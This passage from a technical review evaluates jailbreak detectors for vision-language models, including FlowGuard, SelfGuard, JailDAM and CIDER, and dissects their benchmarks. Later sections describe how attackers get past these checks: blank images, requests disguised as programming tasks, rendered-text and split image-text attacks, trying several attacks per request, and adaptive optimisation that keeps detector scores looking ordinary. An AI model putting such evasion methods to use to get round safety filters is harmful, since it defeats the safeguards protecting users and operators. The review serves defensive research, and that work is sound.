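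A simple experiment could separate these two explanations by keeping FigStep's layout and instruction but typing a harmless request into the image, such as steps for baking bread. If FlowGuard passed those images, it would be responding to the harm. If it blocked them, it would be responding to an unfamiliar kind of task, which would be a problem for a firm whose customers upload forms, slides or screenshots of instructions. The harmless test sets don't settle this because they consist mostly of questions about photographs. One of them, MOSSBench, does count against the crudest version of the worry, since it contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and accuracy on it fell only from 82.1% to 79.5% with FlowGuard.

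### Access and running time

FlowGuard needs first-token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open model but not through a commercial interface that returns only the text of the answer. A firm using such an interface could try computing the four numbers on a small open model placed in front of the commercial one. But the numbers would then describe how the small model combines image and text, and Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard only with predictions from the model it protects.

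Yeon and colleagues also tested FlowGuard on GPT-4.1-mini, with only partial access to its token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens, and they spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This can distort entropy considerably. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an unseen remainder of 5% adds about 1 bit, more than the entire gap between the joint and separate entropies in the worked example. The errors partly cancel in synergy if the remainder is similar in all three runs. The nine attacks had an average success rate of 10.4%, compared with about 9.0% on LLaVA-1.5, and Yeon and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing probabilities. The two models differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to keep only LLaVA's 20 highest probabilities and measure how much worse the detector becomes.

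The 1.3 seconds per input cover all three runs. Yeon and colleagues measured 4.5 seconds for MirrorCheck on the same hardware. FlowGuard's runs don't depend on one another, so a firm with spare capacity could do them at the same time. A firm that runs its own model could also continue the answer from the joint run, so that only the other two runs would add computation. An API customer would normally pay to process the image three times for each accepted request, once each for the image-only run, the joint run and the answer.

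## Learning what ordinary image-text pairs look like: SelfGuard and related detectors

Jing and colleagues' SelfGuard detector learns from CLIP embeddings of the image and text, so one detector can serve any model, whereas a firm has to refit FlowGuard for every new model. SelfGuard trains on harmless pairs and deliberately corrupted copies of them. It separates attacks from harmless inputs very well on standard benchmarks, and its mismatch score accounts for a good part of this performance. But much simpler methods do about as well on nearly the same test, possibly by detecting which dataset each input comes from.

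### JailDAM's memory of unsafe concepts

SelfGuard builds on a detector that Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, trained without any examples of attacks. They had GPT-4o turn a list of content policies into short concepts, 40 per category, such as "black market" and "identity theft". The CLIP embeddings of these concepts form a memory. JailDAM then measures how an input's closeness is spread over the concepts. If f is the embedding of the image or text, d is its length and p_j is the embedding of concept j, that concept's share is

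$$z_j=\frac{\exp(f\cdot p_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_k \exp(f\cdot p_k/\sqrt d)}$$

As in ReCon, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct these scores for harmless inputs, and a large error signals a possible attack. Suppose there are three concepts, and a question about a beach photo has shares of (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). The autoencoder reconstructs them as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), with a squared error of 0.0002. A request about selling stolen goods has shares of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Such shares were rare in its training data, so the autoencoder reconstructs them as (0.45, 0.28, 0.27), with a squared error of 0.18.

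The shares always sum to 1, so they show which concepts are closest to the input but not whether any of them is close. An input unrelated to every concept can have the same shares as one equally close to them all. The error therefore measures how unusual the pattern of shares is, which is only an indirect measure of harm.

JailDAM also updates its memory during use. When an input's largest share passes a threshold, JailDAM replaces the least-used concept with the part of the input's embedding that the closest concepts don't explain. Nian and colleagues report that this raises AUROC on FigStep from 0.838 to 0.945, although their main results give 0.961 for the same set. The test stream contained 528 attacks and 218 harmless inputs, so most updates probably came from attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so most updates there would come from harmless inputs and could gradually fill the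 memory of unsafe concepts with harmless ones.

### How SelfGuard spoils harmless pairs

SelfGuard keeps the concept memory and adds two further scores. It starts from only 239 harmless pairs and spoils them in three ways.

| Spoiling | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | Half of the copies get another pair's question. In a quarter, a language model replaces key nouns in the question. In the last quarter, a black area covers half the image. | Probability that image and text don't belong together |
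| Harmful concept | A description of an unsafe concept goes into the question at a random position, and a phrase for it goes onto the image. | Autoencoder's error on the concept shares |
| Manipulated format | A role-play instruction goes into the question, and an innocent phrase such as "cute puppy" goes onto the image. | Closeness to manipulated versions compared with harmless rewordings |

The mismatch score m comes from the small classifier described earlier. The concept score r adds the squared errors for the image and the text. For the format score, SelfGuard joins the two embeddings into one list and measures its similarity s⁺ to a harmless variation, such as a cropped image with a paraphrased question, and its similarity s⁻ to a manipulated one:

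$$t=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

If the input is equally similar to both, t is 0.69. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, t falls to 0.51. The final suspicion score is a weighted sum, E = αm + βt + γr, with weights that SelfGuard learns during training.

The published formulas don't make clear how the last two kinds of spoiling affect the result. During training, a classifier learns to name the inserted concept, but the concept score uses only the autoencoder's error, so the inserted concepts can affect that score only if training also changes the memory or CLIP itself. The format score compares CLIP embeddings directly, but Jing and colleagues don't specify which harmless and manipulated versions it uses for a new input. Anyone reimplementing SelfGuard would need to consult the released code.

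### Results and the share due to consistency

The main tests used attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, a set of 28,000 attacks that are mostly text jailbreaks. The harmless inputs were 218 questions about pictures from MM-Vet, a general benchmark for multimodal models. The training pairs were added in a later version of MM-Vet. Jing and colleagues also tested every combination of the three scores and obtained the following AUROCs.

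| Scores used | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Concepts | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Format | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| Mismatch and concepts | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Mismatch and format | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.920 |
| Concepts and format | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

The mismatch score is the best single score on two of the three sets, and dropping it lowers performance by 0.05 to 0.09. Consistency, as SelfGuard measures it, therefore accounts for much of the detector's performance. But the other two scores together do about as well as the mismatch score alone, so the scores seem to capture much of the same information.

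The concept score does best on MM-SafetyBench, possibly because of the 13 categories in SelfGuard's memory. These follow JailDAM's list, which closely matches the benchmark's 13 scenarios. Although SelfGuard trained on no attacks from the benchmark, it did have a list of the benchmark's topics.

The mismatch score's 0.905 on FigStep is more surprising, because an image of typed instructions matches a request to act on them. The classifier may be detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than mismatch. It was trained on a few hundred pairs, mostly ordinary pictures with questions, and a page of typed text could look unlike all of them.

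A firm would also have to choose a threshold for flagging inputs. The published precision and recall figures are consistent with a test of 218 attacks and 218 harmless inputs. On that basis, SelfGuard flagged 200 attacks and 12 harmless inputs at a threshold of 0.45. Raising the threshold to 0.50 reduced false alarms to two but also reduced detected attacks to 150. Lowering it to 0.35 caught every attack but increased false alarms to 38. Jing and colleagues used real attacks from MM-SafetyBench and 60 harmless inputs to set thresholds for their other tests, so only the training is free of harmful data.

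SelfGuard also did well on perturbation attacks, with AUROCs between 0.964 and 0.999 depending on how much the pixels could change. Those figures are all consistent with a test on just 40 attacks and 40 harmless inputs. If the text stated the harmful request openly, as it normally does in this kind of attack, the concept score could have caught many of the attacks without using the image.

SelfGuard adds a warning to suspicious requests before they reach the model, rather than blocking them. For the most suspicious requests, it adds an instruction to refuse. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 116 of 218 MM-SafetyBench attacks without any defense and 217 with SelfGuard. AdaShield-S, which puts a fixed warning before every request and needs no detector, also reached 217, with one wrong refusal compared with none for SelfGuard. The detector was much more useful on LLaVA-1.5, where the fixed warning led to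 many more refusals of harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newer model, may be better at deciding when a warning applies.

### Reading the model's internal states

JailDAM and SelfGuard need only the image and the text. A detector with access to the model's weights can also look inside the model for signs that a request is harmful. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of about 20 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". At each layer, it takes the model's hidden state (its internal numbers) at the last position of the input and converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then measures the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector with 1 for each refusal word and 0 elsewhere.

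HiddenDetect uses a dozen example prompts to find which layers respond most to harm. In LLaVA-1.6-7B these are layers 16 to 29. It adds up the similarity over these layers to get its suspicion score, and it needs no training. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaks in later layers when a jailbreak includes an image, and that attacks with later peaks succeed more often.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, replace the word list with a small linear classifier at each layer. The classifiers learn to separate 100 harmless inputs from 100 plainly harmful ones, none of them jailbreaks. For a new input, each classifier gives a probability of harm, and an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs checks whether the sequence of probabilities looks ordinary. The method works because jailbreaks mostly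 change what the model does in its last layers, and in the middle layers the probability of harm stays clearly higher than for harmless inputs.

Neither method tests whether the image and text fit together, and a firm that accesses its model through an API can't use either. Both are fast on a model the firm runs itself. Liang and colleagues measured 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input and an average AUROC of 0.9999 on each of three models.

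However, results for the same detector can differ widely between papers. Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 for HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with attacks from MM-SafetyBench and harmless inputs from MM-Vet. Nian and colleagues report 0.827 with the same model and benchmarks. SelfGuard's main comparison reuses the lower figure, along with Nian and colleagues' other results for rival detectors. A lead of a few hundredths in such a comparison is weak evidence that one detector is better.

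### Detecting attacks or recognising datasets?

Most of these tests use attacks from jailbreak benchmarks and harmless inputs from an unrelated benchmark such as MM-Vet. The two sets of inputs also differ in picture style, question length and layout, so a detector could score well by relying on those differences instead of detecting harm.

The best evidence that this matters comes from Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They repeated JailDAM's test with textbook outlier detection. One version measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average harmless input after allowing for how much harmless inputs vary in each direction:

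$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here z represents the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet. This method uses no list of unsafe concepts and does not measure consistency. It reached an overall AUROC of 0.994 with LLaVA's hidden states and 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a general encoder for images and text. The FLAVA result is about the same as SelfGuard's. The two experiments split MM-Vet differently, so the exact ranking means little. But a detector can evidently score near 0.98 on this kind of test without any information about what makes a request harmful.

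Liang and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence. They compared the same attacks with two sets of harmless inputs, one from a later version of MM-Vet and one from SEED-Bench, another general benchmark. The table gives average AUROCs over five attacks on LLaVA-1.6.

| Detector | Harmless inputs from SEED-Bench | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.55 | 0.55 |
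| JailGuard | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Liang and colleagues' detector | 1.00 | 0.98 |

JailGuard went from moderately useful to slightly worse than guessing, although the attacks were the same. CIDER's low average partly reflects attacks it wasn't designed to catch, but it scored only 0.35 against SEED-Bench on the perturbation attack of Qi and colleagues, which it does target. CIDER usually scored ordinary questions about pictures as more suspicious than the attacks. This fits the earlier concern about ordinary questions that match their pictures.

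Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard for the same problem by training it on one benchmark and taking the harmless test inputs from another. With training on MM-Vet, AUROC was 0.977 for harmless inputs from MM-Vet and 0.972 for those from SEED-Bench. With training on SEED-Bench, it was 0.947 for harmless inputs from SEED-Bench and 0.940 for those from MM-Vet. SelfGuard therefore doesn't depend on recognising MM-Vet in particular. But both benchmarks consist of questions about pictures, and the attacks still came from JailBreakV-28K, so SelfGuard could be separating one general type of dataset from another.

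The second test is better designed. It uses harmless questions from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, typed into images in the style of FigStep. Fonts, sizes and colours vary in the same way for harmless and harmful images. SelfGuard scored 0.998 and JailDAM only 0.545. This would be strong evidence if both groups of images also came with the same text. Every harmless image came with the instruction "Answer the question in the image", whereas the usual FigStep instruction is to fill in the empty items of a numbered list. Jing and colleagues don't report giving both groups the same instruction. If the instructions differed, a detector could have separated the groups perfectly from the text alone.

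The score itself is a reason for caution, because SelfGuard did better on this supposedly harder test than on plain FigStep against MM-Vet, where it scored 0.982, and because its false-alarm rate in another test was highest for harmless requests with alarming words. Repeating the experiment with one instruction for all the images would be an easy way to resolve this doubt.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

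Hua and colleagues have a more basic objection to training only on harmless data. Such a detector learns what harmless inputs usually look like and flags anything very different, so it can't distinguish an attack from a harmless input of a new kind. They trained JailDAM on MM-Vet and added two unfamiliar harmless sets to the test, one of questions about medical scans and one of plain text instructions. AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706, and precision, the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, fell from 95% to 57%. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so JailDAM scored the medical questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

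Unfamiliarity may be only part of the explanation. JailDAM's list of harmful categories includes health consultation, so a question about a scan could be close to the unsafe concepts in its memory. If so, a shorter list might fix the problem. The plain text instructions were also new but had low errors, so JailDAM does not treat all unfamiliar inputs as attacks.

Hua and colleagues propose an alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring, that also uses examples of attacks. A small network reduces a middle layer's hidden state at the last input position to 256 numbers. The suspicion score is the input's distance to the nearest harmless examples minus its distance to the nearest attacks. Suppose a question about a scan and a jailbreak both lie 0.8 from the harmless examples, but the scan question lies 1.3 from the known attacks and the jailbreak lies 0.3 from them. A detector trained only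 on harmless inputs would treat the two alike, whereas the contrastive score is −0.5 for the scan question and 0.5 for the jailbreak.

To test this, Hua and colleagues built a harder benchmark. More than half of the harmless inputs, and more than half of the harmful ones, come from sources that supply both kinds, so a detector can't separate them by recognising the source alone. The table gives results with LLaVA-1.6-7B as the protected model. The last two rows are versions of Representational Contrastive Scoring, one using Mahalanobis distances and one using distances to individual examples.

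| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder trained on attacks | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive, nearest examples | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |

Adding attack examples to JailDAM clearly helps, but mostly by catching more attacks. The original complaint was false alarms, yet the false positive rate at the chosen thresholds fell by less than three percentage points, and even the best contrastive version flagged one harmless input in ten.

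The version of JailDAM with two autoencoders reached 0.915 on this benchmark using only CLIP embeddings, so a firm without access to the model's weights can get much of the benefit of using internal states. Hua and colleagues conclude that good detection needs those states, because simple classifiers on FLAVA embeddings scored only about 0.6, but that seems too strong. The gap of about 0.07 between JailDAM and detection with internal states is a fairer estimate of what internal access adds, and part of it may come from other differences between the methods.

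The contrastive approach depends on the attack examples in its training data. It failed to detect attacks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns until Hua and colleagues added five to ten such examples, after which it detected them reliably. A firm using it would have to keep collecting new attacks, which JailDAM and SelfGuard try to avoid.

SelfGuard falls between the two approaches because its spoiled copies stand in for real attacks. Its training is unlikely to teach it that unusual inputs can be harmless, because every spoiled copy counts as suspicious, even a harmless photo paired with someone else's harmless question, and the only variations treated as harmless are mild ones such as cropping and paraphrasing. Running SelfGuard on the medical questions that misled JailDAM would test this directly. A firm whose customers upload scans, forms or technical drawings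 should run a similar test on its own traffic before using it.

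## Which attacks the checks miss

A consistency check can catch an attack only if the attack changes what the check measures. Some attacks don't, because the harm is entirely in the text or because the image and text match. Others do, but an attacker might be able to remove the change without weakening the attack.

### When the image contains nothing to find

A blank image gives CIDER and MirrorCheck nothing to detect, yet it can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Weng and colleagues found that adding one to openly harmful requests raised the average share of harmful answers from 22.6% to 39.9%. The share rose from 29% to 59% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 25% to 73.5% on the larger version of MiniGPT-4, but fell from 7% to 4.5% on Qwen-VL and from 17.5% to 10.5% on InstructBLIP.

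This also limits how much a perfect perturbation detector could help by itself. The strongest perturbation attack in the same tests, ImgJP, had an average success rate of 42.1%. If the detector blocked every altered image, an attacker could switch to a blank image and lose only about two percentage points on average. The detector would help much more on InstructBLIP, where altered images worked far better than a blank one.

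A text filter is the obvious remedy, because the request is written plainly. The five filters that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested blocked an average of 97.4% of plainly written harmful requests, but only 43.4% of the same requests disguised as a programming task. A consistency check can't be expected to catch the disguised requests that the filters miss, because the disguise doesn't involve the image.

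The results of Yeon and colleagues support this. The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5, averaged over their three sets of requests.

| Attack | No detector | CIDER | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 38.2% | 32.6% | 31.9% |
| Many-shot (text) | 56.7% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| ArtPrompt (text) | 51.9% | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| PAIR (text) | 52.6% | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| FigStep (rendered text) | 83.6% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
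| VAJM (perturbation) | 51.6% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| APGD (perturbation) | 56.7% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Universal Master Key (image and text) | 95.0% | 23.3% | 24.8% |
| Colour cipher (image and text) | 93.6% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces (image and text) | 86.9% | 25.0% | 26.6% |

CIDER lowered the success rate of the many-shot attack with MM-SafetyBench requests only from 58.4% to 53.9%. Across all three request sets, it stopped between 8% and 13% of the text attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also reduced the number of ordinary VQAv2 questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly by about 6%, so it may have stopped some of the attacks through false alarms rather than by detecting them.

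A conventional safety classifier does much better against the three text attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which checks the text and image together for prohibited content, held their success rates to between 5.8% and 8.5% with MM-SafetyBench requests, which is also lower than FlowGuard's 9.1% to 14.2%.

### Attacks that need both the image and the text

The last three attacks in the table use image and text jointly. CIDER and MirrorCheck cut their success rates from around 90% to roughly 22–28% on each set of requests. These results are only limited evidence about split attacks in the strict sense. Universal Master Key and Jailbreak in Pieces both depend on images altered by optimisation, so a denoiser has something to remove.

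VLSU, the benchmark of inputs that become harmful only in combination, provides a better test. Yeon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of household chemicals with a question about what to cook with them. Without any added jailbreak technique, requests from this benchmark succeeded 36.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. As the definitions of the two measures predict, the checks lowered this rate only slightly, to 31.2% with CIDER and 30.6% with MirrorCheck. About five in six of the requests that succeeded without a check still got through.

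On the same requests, the success rate was 3.1% with FlowGuard and 5.5% with Llama Guard 4. A detector can evidently catch harmful combinations without measuring consistency, but it has to consider what the image and text mean together, which neither CIDER nor MirrorCheck does. Once an attacker disguised the VLSU requests, the success rates of attacks that use the image rose to between 17.5% and 28.4% with Llama Guard 4, but stayed below 9% with FlowGuard.

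Dividing an openly harmful request between image and text seems to be a poor substitute for a real split attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which succeeded only 34% and 18% of the time with no defense. In one version the model often failed to combine the pieces, and in the other the harmful part was still legible in the image, so the model recognised it and refused. A text filter called WildGuard lowered the 34% success rate only to 28%, but lowered it to 5% when the system first transcribed the image and added the words to the user's text. They point out that these tests don't cover pairs whose halves are both harmless, because every HarmBench request is already harmful as a whole.

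### The dispute over rendered text

Published results for CIDER on rendered text look incompatible. Xu and colleagues do not claim that CIDER works on rendered text. Two of them, Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang, also worked on MMJ-Bench, which tested CIDER only on perturbation attacks.

*Blind, Not Weak*, from July 2026, tested CIDER on six kinds of rendered image and found an AUROC of 0.515, almost exactly the level of chance. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless images, CIDER caught 1% of the attacks, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. To block half of the attacks, it had to block half of the harmless inputs. By contrast, Yeon and colleagues report that CIDER cut FigStep's success rate from 84.0% to 15.6% on MM-SafetyBench requests, so it must have blocked at least 68 of every 100 FigStep inputs.

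| | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Yeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | DnCNN, one pass | Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight cleaned versions |
| Threshold | Every possible value, measured against harmless rendered images | None given |
| What they measured | How well the score separates attacks from harmless inputs | Share of attacks that led to harmful answers |
| Known problem | Scores computed in the wrong CLIP embedding space | Not the denoiser that Xu and colleagues used |
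| Result | AUROC 0.515 | 84.0% → 15.6% |

Neither experiment is a clean test of the published method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained their scores before their code was corrected, so a faithful version might do better. But there is little reason to expect much improvement, because a rendered-text attack gives CIDER neither a harmful query to compare with the image nor optimised noise to remove. The run of CIDER's official code, with an average AUROC of 0.655 on rendered-text and generated images, also suggests that the signal is weak.

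The difference in scoring can't explain the conflict, because an attack success rate can't fall by 68 points unless the detector blocks at least 68% of inputs. The denoiser is a more likely cause, though this inference is untested. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, tends to garble small lettering when it redraws a picture. FigStep's text describes the numbered list shown in its image. If redrawing ruins the list, the similarity between image and text should fall sharply, and CIDER would flag the input, even for a harmless shopping list.

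That would also mean both results could be right. A detector that flags most pictures of text, harmful or not, would stop FigStep and still let through most photographs in VQAv2. But it would score close to 0.5 when asked to separate harmful pictures of text from harmless ones, which is the comparison in *Blind, Not Weak*.

Two odd results from Yeon and colleagues fit this explanation. CIDER missed 19% of the successful FigStep attacks and 24% of the successful VAJM ones, even though it was designed for VAJM and not for FigStep. CIDER and MirrorCheck also measure different things, yet their success rates on LLaVA-1.5 never differ by more than 1.8 percentage points across 30 combinations of attack and request set. Both detectors relied on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in these experiments, so perhaps both were mainly detecting pictures that it reproduces badly, such as typed pages, colour codes and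 images full of noise. If so, they should also flag blurred photographs, and both detectors did lose about a third of LLaVA's correct answers on VizWiz.

The 15.6% is therefore best read as a result for one modified version of CIDER. Testing that version on harmless instructions typed in FigStep's layout, as suggested earlier for FlowGuard, would show fairly quickly whether it responds to harmful content or just to text in the image. For a firm worried about rendered text, transcribing the image and filtering the words is much better supported.

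### An attacker who can choose

Most papers report a success rate for each attack and then an average, but an attacker can try several attacks on the same request. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 harmful requests, for an average of 10%. An attacker who tries all three gets harmful answers to 30 requests if each attack succeeds on a different ten, but only 10 if they all succeed on the same ten.

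Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure this by counting a request as broken if any attack in a fixed set succeeds on it. If B is the set of requests, A the set of attacks, and s_a(b) is 1 when attack a succeeds on request b and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in A}s_a(b)$$

The evaluation used eleven attacks, five through text and six through images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no defense, the attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average, but at least one attack succeeded on 89% of the requests. With the best single filter in front of the model, the average fell to about 17%, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell only to 66%. In most of the tests, the average understated this combined rate by a factor of about four.

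Blocking more inputs doesn't necessarily lower the combined rate. In the test, CIDER blocked up to 9% of the attack inputs but protected no additional requests, because another attack still worked on every affected request. The faulty implementation makes the 9% unreliable as a measure of CIDER, but the same thing can happen with any detector that covers only some attacks. With transcription added to the filters, 18% to 27% of the requests were vulnerable only to the disguise as a programming task, so blocking the other attacks didn't protect them.

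The same reasoning applies to the results for consistency checks. Against CIDER, the nine attacks that Yeon and colleagues ran with MM-SafetyBench requests had an average success rate of 28.4%. An attacker who always used the many-shot attack would succeed 53.9% of the time, and one who chose the best attack for each request would do at least as well.

FlowGuard has no weakness as large as that. The nine attacks succeeded against it 9.0% of the time on average, and the most successful reached 14.2%. If all nine used the same requests, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must be between 14.2% and 81%. It would be about 57% if the attacks succeeded independently of one another. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are easier than others for every attack. Yeon and colleagues could calculate it from the results they already have.

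The combined rate has drawbacks too. It gives the grader eleven chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the grader made that mistake 2% of the time, independently for each answer, it would count about 20% of requests as broken even if every attack had failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that repeating the whole experiment changed individual results by up to 10 percentage points. And an attacker may need up to eleven attempts, which a firm can discourage by suspending accounts that trigger several blocks in a row. The rate for a real attacker probably lies between the two measures, and closer to the combined one if the firm doesn't watch for repeated attempts.

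### Attackers who know the detector

All the results so far come from attackers who don't try to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and looks for inputs that jailbreak the model without being flagged.

Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard against an attacker with access to the model's gradients. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping four measurements close to their average for harmless inputs. A weight determined how much the second aim counted. FlowGuard blocks inputs whose suspicion score is above 0.5.

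| Weight on looking ordinary | Attack success rate | Suspicion score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

The attacker could succeed or look ordinary, but not both at any of these four settings. This is encouraging, and more than most papers on these detectors offer. But the table omits the most useful number, which is the share of attacks that both succeed and pass FlowGuard. The success rates appear to describe the attack before FlowGuard blocks anything, since Yeon and colleagues label a row with a 94.5% success rate as detected. The scores are presumably averages, so at a weight of 1 some of the successful attacks may have scored below 0.5 and got through.

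The score also crosses the threshold somewhere in the wide gap between the last two settings. Linear interpolation between them gives a success rate of about 12% when the average score reaches 0.5. That would be tolerable, since it is close to the success rate of ordinary attacks against FlowGuard, but the interpolation is only a guess. Yeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacker targeted a stand-in for the suspicion score rather than the score itself, so a more capable attacker might do better.

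Another test used an attack that altered the image and the text separately so that each pushed the model towards the same compliant opening. The attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without a detector and 11.2% with FlowGuard. Synergy, FlowGuard's measure of whether the model becomes more certain with both inputs, averaged −0.31 for these attacks and 0.42 for comparable harmless inputs. This result addresses the concern that FlowGuard only checks whether image and text favour the same word. The test wasn't fully adaptive, because the attacker didn't try to keep the four measurements at normal levels.

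Xu and colleagues report no test of CIDER against an attacker who knows about it. Their tests with different queries, models and a second perturbation attack all use images made without regard to the detector. MirrorCheck's adaptive tests concern attackers who want a wrong caption. Jing and colleagues say SelfGuard is meant to learn departures from ordinary image-text pairs that carry over to new attacks, not to cover every possible attack. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't address an attacker who searches for inputs that SelfGuard classifies as ordinary. SelfGuard has public code and doesn't depend on the protected model, so an attacker could practise on a copy without sending the firm any requests.

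### Is detection easier than resisting the attack?

Noticing that an image has been tampered with may not be easier than processing it correctly, though detectors appeal partly because it sounds easier. In research on image classifiers, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detectors of altered images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and Florian Tramèr later proved a general result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022).

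Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an original image correctly without flagging it, and either correctly labels or flags every altered version within some distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn this into a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2 without flagging any.

1. Give the input to the original system. If the system doesn't flag it, return its label.
2. If the system flags the input, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system doesn't flag, and return the label of that image.

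The search always finds an unflagged image, because the original is unflagged and within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must have labelled it correctly. If ε is a change of 8 brightness levels per pixel, for example, the new classifier resists changes of up to 4.

The search would take far too long to run as a practical defense, but the argument is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector catches all alterations of a certain size, then a classifier that resists alterations half as large must exist, and researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build. A claim of near-perfect detection therefore implies progress on that harder problem too.

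Tramèr's reduction best fits MirrorCheck's original task, where an attacker alters a photograph to change its caption or label. An image classifier that flags a picture of a dog still hasn't labelled it as a dog, and the reduction recovers that label. The reduction fits jailbreaks less well because refusing is already the right response to a harmful request, and blocking is a form of refusal. When the text states the request openly, a filter that reads only the text resists every possible image perturbation, and building one requires no progress on image classification.

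The proof also doesn't cover rendered-text or split attacks, because these aren't small changes to a harmless original. Tramèr's result therefore doesn't show that detecting jailbreaks is hopeless. It is still a good reason to distrust high detection rates on perturbations until someone has tested the detector against attackers who know about it, especially when the detector depends on the image.

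### Does success conflict with looking ordinary?

A more optimistic argument holds that an attack has to carry its harmful content somewhere, so hiding it from the detector also hides it from the model. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, try to derive this conflict from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let X be the harmful answer that the attacker wants, chosen from a set 𝒳 of possible answers, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the text and the image. The chance P_e that the model produces something other than X satisfies

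$$P_e\ \ge\ \frac{H(X)-I(X;Y_1,Y_2)-1}{\log_2|\mathcal X|}$$

H(X) is the uncertainty about which answer the attacker wants, and I is how much information the text and image give about that answer. Kao and colleagues illustrate the formula with a list of 1,730 prohibited words and phrases, for which the denominator is 10.76. If H(X) is 10 bits, the attack must fail at least 65% of the time when the input provides 2 bits of information, and at least 9% of the time when it provides 8.

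The inequality is correct, but an attacker can easily satisfy it. Ten bits are enough to pick one request out of 1,024, and a small photograph can hold many thousands of bits. An input can therefore contain all the information the model needs and still look ordinary. The inequality also counts any answer other than X as a failure, but an attacker may accept a range of harmful answers.

The argument linking information to detection is even weaker. Kao and colleagues measure how conspicuous an image is by dividing it into two regions and comparing their pixel entropy, which is roughly how varied the brightness is in each. They argue that making the two regions equally varied also minimises the information about the harmful answer, but an image with the same harmful sentence in its top and bottom halves has equal entropy in both, and the sentence is still readable.

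Their own experiments also don't show a consistent conflict between evading detection and jailbreaking the model. The entropy detector had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on images from the Hades attack, but only 0.45 to 0.62 on a new attack designed to look natural. On LLaVA, the natural-looking attack succeeded 39% of the time on average, compared with 37% for FigStep and 36% for the perturbation attack of Qi and colleagues. The same requests succeeded 34% of the time with no attack, so none of the three added much. On Gemini, the natural-looking attack succeeded less often than Hades, at 17% compared with 25%. On ChatGPT-4o, both averaged about 1%.

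Better evidence for a conflict comes from systems that examine the request itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a system that restates each request plainly and filters the restatement. When an automated attacker could revise a request up to eight times using the system's responses, the attack success rate rose from 7% to between 31% and 38%. The system answered 94% of the requests, but most of the answers were harmless because the revisions had removed the harmful part. For example, a request for a slanted account of the Korean War became a request for a balanced article on its origins. Letting the attacker use images as well made no clear difference, because pictures too degraded for the system to transcribe were also hard for the model to read.

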